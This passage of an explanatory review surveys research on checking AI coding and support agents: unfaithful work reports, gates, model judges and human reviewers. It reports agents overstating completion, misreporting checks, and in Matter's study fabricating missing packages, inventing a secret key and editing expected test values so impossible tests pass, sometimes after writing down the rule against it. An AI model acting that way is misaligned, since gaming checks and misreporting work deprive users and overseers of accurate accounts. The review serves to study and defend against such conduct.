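Users often read the agent's report instead of the gate's log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines such reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. They classified 339 false or unsupported claims from 258 cases by type and set aside another 56 because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

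| Type of claim | Number | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates how complete the work is | 110 | 32% |
| Overstates the conditions the work can handle | 71 | 21% |
| Treats an intermediate result as proof that the work functions | 56 | 17% |
| Misreports the result of a check | 21 | 6% |
| Misreports which actions took place, when, or what they changed | 13 | 4% |

The other claims mostly concern wrong attributions and faulty explanations. Some claims have more than one label.

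A gate that checks only whether the agent took a required action would help mainly with the last row, because the agent had done real work before making most of the other claims. In one session, the agent had to replace text fields with a drop-down list. It updated one form and the program built without errors, so it reported that all changes were in place. But other controls on the same page still used text fields. A gate that required a modified file and a successful build would have passed this work.

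A recorded event can also belong to the wrong version. One agent reported that its new fix was "deployed and healthy" and had a real health check to support this, but the check was of an older version that was still running. A gate whose witness criterion required a successful health check would have passed this report unless it also compared version numbers.

The shares in the table depend on how the researchers found the cases. A user who tries a broken feature will notice the fault, but may never notice that the agent skipped an internal review. Skipped steps could therefore be more common than the table shows.

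To estimate how often reports contain such claims, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 usable reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%) and two or more in 100. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. The researchers say the result describes this sample and is not a rate for all coding agents.

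They also built a model judge called FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the trace. On 409 of these reports, it flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model flagged only 60% of the unfaithful claims when prompted simply to find them. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file that a successful installation normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed.

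The classification describes how a claim differs from the records, but not why the agent made the claim. Some cases look like plain mistakes. One agent created four files for pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when it was 10, and it is hard to see what the agent could have gained from this. Claims of completion are more ambiguous, because an agent that misunderstands how much work remains can write the same report as one that knows it has stopped early.

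### Invented packages that make tests pass

Deliberate evasion is easier to recognise when a task can't be done honestly. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested agents that prepare a computer to run an existing program. Matter built programs that require a package the agent cannot obtain, for example because it is on an unreachable company server. The program's tests can pass only if the agent writes a stand-in for the package or changes the tests, so every pass is a false accept.

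Matter first used two published systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. Repo2Run's completion check confirms only that the test software can load the tests, not that they pass. SetupX adds several model judges. The agents fabricated the missing package in almost every early run, and both systems usually recorded these runs as successful. In a harder case, SetupX's agent needed a secret key to verify a signature. It invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

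Fabricating a package might be an honest misunderstanding when no rule forbids stand-ins, since programmers often use them in tests. Matter added a ban on stand-ins to SetupX's prompt, along with an instruction to report that setup was impossible. The share of runs with a fabricated package fell from 16 of 16 to 15 of 24, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Putting the same rule in the program's documentation made no clear difference (21 of 24, compared with 24 of 24 without it), partly because many agents never opened the file.

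Some agents wrote down the rule before breaking it. One noted that it should report the failure, then reconsidered and described its stand-in as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". This is much stronger evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than a false claim of completion, because the agent had stated what it was supposed to do. Matter cautions that the logs show what agents wrote before acting, but not necessarily why they acted. Matter counted a run as fabricated whenever the tests passed, so the count doesn't show how many agents tried to hide the stand-in.

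To find out what would stop this, Matter built a simpler agent and tested measures adapted from research on reward hacking, in which a system passes a check without doing the intended task. The table shows how many of 16 runs involved cheating with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Measures | Qwen | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
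| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also bans stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct ban in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct ban, reporting tool, and an automatic end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect on its own, and neither model used it in that condition. It became useful once the agent also had a rule that named the forbidden behaviour. With that rule alone, Qwen cheated in 3 of 16 runs and kept trying in the other 13 until it reached the 60-step limit. Like the agents behind Moreira's faulty gate, it had no workable way to finish. With the reporting tool and the automatic end added, 15 of 16 runs ended in a report of failure. The drop in cheating from 3 runs to none could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and Matter did not test the automatic end separately.

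Matter then added the combination in the last row to the two published systems, using Qwen. In SetupX, cheating fell from 15 of 16 runs to 7, and to none when the agent could file its report through a tool call instead of a line of text. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed the impossible tests with the tool call. Cheating stopped there only after Matter also replaced the original prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder to pass them that had followed every step.

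These measures did not make the agents give up when setup was possible. Matter included a program that could be set up with a documented preparation script, and the agents completed the setup in every graded run without reporting a problem. The tests covered only two programs that could not be set up and one that could, so rates of cheating and false refusal could differ on other setup problems.

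## Adding model judges, executable tests and human reviewers

Work that passes a structural gate can still be wrong, so designers often add a check of its content. A model judge can assess the work, a program can run or recalculate it, or a person can read it. All of these can catch errors that structural gates miss, but they take computing or staff time and sometimes reject good work.

### Gates and judges in the VReAct pilot

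Afoud and Wu measured gates and judges separately in one system, VReAct. The agent answered five questions from MuSiQue that each need four linked facts. It searched 20 paragraphs per question, of which about four support the answer, and normally had 12 steps. The agent, the planner and the judges all used the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The pilot consists of 47 runs with five versions of the agent:

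| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Loop with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Guards, gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Guards, gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

No version gave a wrong answer, but the agents without checks never submitted an answer. Half of their runs reached the 12-step limit. In the other half, which had no step limit, the agent called the same tool until the model's provider cut it off.

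The gates, which needed no model calls, rejected 24 outputs, and 8 of these rejections led to a correction. The judges rejected 3, and 1 led to a correction. These counts are not strong evidence for the gates, because a rejection counted as a correction if the agent then submitted a different answer that the checks accepted, whether or not that answer was right.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The model ran at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most likely next word, and Afoud and Wu report that the second run of each question repeated the first exactly. Eight correct answers in ten runs therefore amount to four correct answers to five questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 99%. (They say the same of the version with a planner but no judges, but one success in ten runs can't come from five identical pairs.)

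The guards may also account for much of the improvement. One of them blocks identical repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that it alone could plausibly have prevented the loops that ended the unverified runs. They plan to test the guards and gates separately.

The judges made one correction. The agent had submitted a placeholder, with dots where the answer should have been, and all seven answer gates had accepted it. Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate for this error in three lines of code. They suggest running a judge during development and writing a gate for each error it catches repeatedly, which works for errors with a recognisable form.

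The count of three rejections evidently leaves out a second judge, which assessed the plan before the agent started. It rejected every plan in all five runs where it was switched on, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so the planner could not satisfy this objection. The program then dropped the plan and let the agent work on the question without one, and four of the five runs succeeded. Across the pilot, only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct. The plan judge improved the results by blocking harmful plans, even though its objections had no merit.

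### A chain of well-formed answers

The earlier example of a chain of lookups that led to James Cook comes from this pilot. The question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. An agent with a planner and gates worked through this plan:

| Lookup | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico (correct) |
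| 2. The navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| 3. The explorer of the east coast of the region found in lookup 2 | James Cook (wrong) |
| 4. The navigator named in lookup 3 | None before the budget ran out |

All three results passed the step gates, even though lookup 3 needs a region and lookup 2 returned a person. Afoud and Wu propose a gate that compares the type a lookup returns with the type the next lookup needs, which would have stopped this chain without a model call. They have not built it, and it would still accept a chain in which lookup 2 returned the wrong region.

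The plan was faulty before the agent looked anything up, because the second lookup was for somebody's father and the question was about who explored a coast. The plan gates check for problems like duplicate steps and references to steps that don't exist, so they didn't catch this one. Catching it requires understanding the question, which a judge could in principle do, but a judge that rejects every plan can't distinguish this plan from a sound one.

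Afoud and Wu also tried two larger models outside the controlled comparison. These agents no longer got stuck without checks, but on harder questions they sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence did not support. The answer judge repeatedly rejected answers like these, but no gate did. In some, the agent had inferred a plausible name that it never found in the text. Afoud and Wu don't give counts, but these observations are a reason to repeat the pilot with stronger models and measure how often this happens.

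### Restricting what the judge decides

*Reveree* describes a narrower use of a judge. The paper scores agents that take apart a compiled program to recover hidden text, called a flag. The scoring divides this work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag.

For each stage, fixed rules check the tool calls and their outputs and return "confirm", "deny" or "abstain". They confirm a stage if the recorded result is what the stage requires, such as a validated flag for the last stage. They deny the stage of mapping the program's structure if the agent never called a tool that could reveal it. They abstain on stages that consist of understanding, such as stating the conditions a valid input must meet.

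The judge sees only the stages on which the rules abstain. The quotation it must give for each stage it credits makes the verdict easier to audit, though the judge can still misread the passage. It also works under three other restrictions:

- It rules on specific stages and gives no overall grade.
- It doesn't learn whether the agent succeeded, since it might assume that a successful agent had understood the program.
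- It sees the actual tool calls and outputs as well as the agent's account of its reasoning.

One of the researchers, who has eight years of experience in reverse engineering, independently labelled 15 runs. The labels matched all 60 verdicts on the mechanical stages and 53 of 60 (88%) on the comprehension stages. Agreement was lowest, at 12 of 15, on whether the agent had stated the conditions for a valid input. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge withheld credit that the researcher gave, and four of the seven came from a single run. The agreement is encouraging, but it is with only one person, who helped to design the study.

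*Reveree* scores runs after they finish and does not control them, but its results suggest what would happen if a gate required agents to recognise the program's core algorithm, one of the comprehension stages. On the harder of two sets of challenges, agents did this in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. On the easier set, they did it in 77% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones, probably because many of those challenges have shortcuts. Such a gate would have blocked mostly failures on the hard set, but a larger share of the successes than of the failures on the easy set.

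### How reliably judges find mistakes

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, each by changing a single step in a correct run. The faults were of six kinds, such as a refund without the required eligibility check.

| Check | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
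| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, shown only the request and reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The smallest model had the highest detection rate, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The detection rate is also misleading for the judge that was given only the reply. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so this judge could not have told them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, because it flagged certain replies whether or not the run was faulty.

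The rules found every fault of four kinds and none of the other two, so they missed 100 of the 300 faulty runs. The judge that checked every step caught 59 of those 100, including all 50 in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. Requiring runs to pass both checks would therefore have stopped 259 faulty runs, compared with 200 for the rules alone. The judge took about ten seconds per run on one workstation, while the rules took almost no time.

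The judge flagged only 9 of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run it missed, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge checked all six steps and marked the procedure as followed. Taking a majority vote of three judgements tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

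Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk. The rules flagged 13 of its 60 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. A new rule on the order of tool calls caught all 50 skipped policies without flagging a correct scripted run, but it also flagged 27 of the model's 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of these may have been real breaches, but a rule that works on scripted runs may still block a lot of ordinary work.

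Mohammadi's judges were small models that are no longer new. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges read 47 failed attempts at software repairs and 10 successful ones, and marked the first mistake in each or reported that there was none. To check the marks, the researchers restarted the agent repeatedly from different points in each failed run and measured

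V(h_t) = probability of success when the agent continues from its history after step t

A large drop in V at a step means that the agent lost much of its chance of success there.

The judges' marks rarely matched these drops. On failed runs, the judges identified the decisive step, the one with the largest drop, in only 7 of their 188 answers. Shen and colleagues measured V on both sides of 95 marked steps and found no drop at 64 of them, though with as few as 16 restarts on each side they could have missed small drops. Restarting the agent at the judges' marks slightly lowered its expected success, while restarting at points chosen from the measurements raised it from 0.44 to 0.57. Those measurements took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, far too many for an ordinary gate.

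The two GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. Some of these marks may be correct, because an agent can make a mistake and recover. But a gate that enforced these verdicts would have stopped eight runs that were going to succeed. GPT-5.5 marked only four of the successful runs and o3 only three, but they found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively.

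Mathematical proofs give a clearer standard, because a step is either justified or not. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps in proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and tested 29 models on the same steps. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones. GPT-5 scored 86.5% at judging steps, but 70.6% when it had to name the first error or report that there was none.

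The weaker models accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2%, and the published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. Using it as a judge behind a gate would have added little protection. These models are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

### Judging one's own work

Early research on self-correction often found that models failed to fix their answers without outside feedback. It was harder to tell whether they lacked the knowledge or did not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is

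1 − (accuracy after an error of its own ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in extended reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the knowledge they needed to correct the errors.

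This is a good reason to show a judge the work as somebody else's, in a new conversation. But Tsui had planted those errors. When errors the models had made themselves were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation may make a model more willing to object, but it doesn't add knowledge the model lacked when it made the error.

Afoud and Wu blame a similar problem for their judges' weak performance. The judges used the same model as the agent and read the same evidence. They propose using a stronger model as the judge but have not yet tested this. The judge would make one or two calls for each part of the task, while the agent makes 7 to 13, so the extra cost could be modest.

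### Running the work and recalculating it

When the content is code, a program can check it by running it. Afoud and Wu sketch how this would work for a fault in which timestamps lose their time zone. Each edit must pass its own tests, and then the assembled program must pass all the others. An edit might pass its own test but break three others that rely on the old format. Finally, the program must pass the test that originally exposed the fault. A judge then has to decide only whether the edit fixes the fault or merely satisfies that test.

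Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, proposes similar checks for economic theory, where a model can write a convincing proof of something false. A claim has to pass four gates before a paper can rely on it:

1. The draft states the claim exactly and marks every gap in the proof.
2. A second model tries to refute the claim, and a person checks its objections.
3. A program tests whatever it can compute. It might simulate a claim about averages, verify an identity by symbolic algebra, or compare a formula for a derivative with numerical estimates.
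4. A reviewer approves the claim, approves it with reservations, or rejects it.

Koren calls all of these gates, but only the numerical one runs as ordinary program code.

Koren tried three ways of working on one problem, the design of incentives for honest grading at a university. In one, OpenAI's Codex refuted three claims by Claude Opus 4.8. One was that a scheme left students' incentives unchanged in every sample. Codex found a small counterexample showing that this was true only on average. A simulation that reported averages would have missed the error, so a numerical check has to test exactly what the claim states.

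In another attempt, a reviewer agent rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading. In a worked case, the scheme gave a higher score to a grader who always gave the same report (−1.130) than to an honest one (−1.348). A model working alone produced the most polished of the three results, which had no numerical check.

Koren did not evaluate the protocol in a controlled comparison. The three attempts differed in more than their checks, and Koren did not count missed errors or mistaken objections. The mathematics in the draft is also unverified. The examples show that these checks can catch work that is well-formed but wrong in substance, but not how often they do.

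### What human reviewers add

Careful human review takes a long time. The grading for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per proof step, including repeated reviews. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied took an average of 61 steps per run. At the same pace, a person would need about 16 hours to review one run, though most of the agent's steps are surely quicker to check than a step in an olympiad proof.

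A human annotator with a background in software engineering also had trouble locating the decisive mistake. The annotator labelled 40 of Shen and colleagues' runs without knowing how they had ended, and marked a mistake in only 1 of the 10 successful runs, far fewer than the GPT-6 judges did. But the agent's chance of success had not fallen at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers measured. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same runs and marked no mistakes in the successful ones, so not all models tend to flag good runs.

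Koren gives the reviewer the narrower job of deciding whether each objection from the second model is sound. Codex raised many false objections, such as treating standard conventions as errors, and Koren found that only inspection could separate these from real ones. With a specific objection, the reviewer at least knows where to look. However, Koren was the only reviewer, and nobody checked Koren's decisions.

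An approval shows little if the reviewer never inspected the work, as when Moreira approved a program without running it. A designer could require a record that the reviewer ran the program or opened the file, but this would be another structural check, and people can open a file without reading it. The restrictions on *Reveree*'s judge might work better, because a reviewer who has to quote the passage behind each decision, and doesn't see the agent's own verdict, would find it harder to approve by habit. The approval should also name the exact version of the work, since Abdo and Brom's orchestrator added four tasks to a list they had already approved.

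### When a judge is worth adding

Afoud and Wu recommend using gates everywhere, because they are free to run, and adding judges only where a designer expects well-formed but unsupported answers. Their pilot weakly supports this. Mohammadi's results are better evidence, since the rules caught two thirds of the planted faults without a false alarm. The judges' failures are another reason to use gates first. One judge rejected every plan, another flagged nearly every run, and the GPT-6 judges found fault with most of the successful runs. Requiring a judge as well as a gate can also block more good work.

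The opposing argument is that stronger models make fewer errors of form, so the remaining errors are the ones that gates can't detect. Afoud and Wu's informal runs with larger models suggest this, as do the customer-service runs that Yu and colleagues scored, in which the fixed rules missed most of the improper successes that the model judge flagged. On *Reveree*'s harder challenges, agents mapped the program's structure in 82% of the failed runs but stated the conditions for a valid input in only 19%. Larger budgets and instructions to persist fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures they targeted, which suggests that lack of understanding was a bigger problem for the agents than lack of time.

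*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix, a hypothesis based on a few models. If it is right, asking a model to check itself will become less useful as models improve, and judges will need knowledge or evidence that the agent doesn't have.

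But stronger models still make errors that a gate can catch. The models that Smyth and colleagues tested often left required files unopened, which ordinary program code can detect. It makes sense to run such gates first because they cost little. It is harder to decide whether to pay for a judge to check work that has already passed.

To help decide whether to add a judge, a designer can have someone carefully read a random sample of the work that passed and estimate how much of it is wrong. Suppose the judge catches 59% of the remaining errors, as Mohammadi's did, and wrongly refuses 3.6% of good work, the highest rate consistent with that judge refusing none of 100 correct runs. If 20 of every 1,000 passing results are wrong, the judge will stop about 12 of them and refuse 35 good ones. If 300 are wrong, it will stop 177 and refuse 25 good ones. The judge is clearly worth adding in the second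 case. In the first, it is worth adding only if a missed error does at least about three times as much harm as a false refusal.
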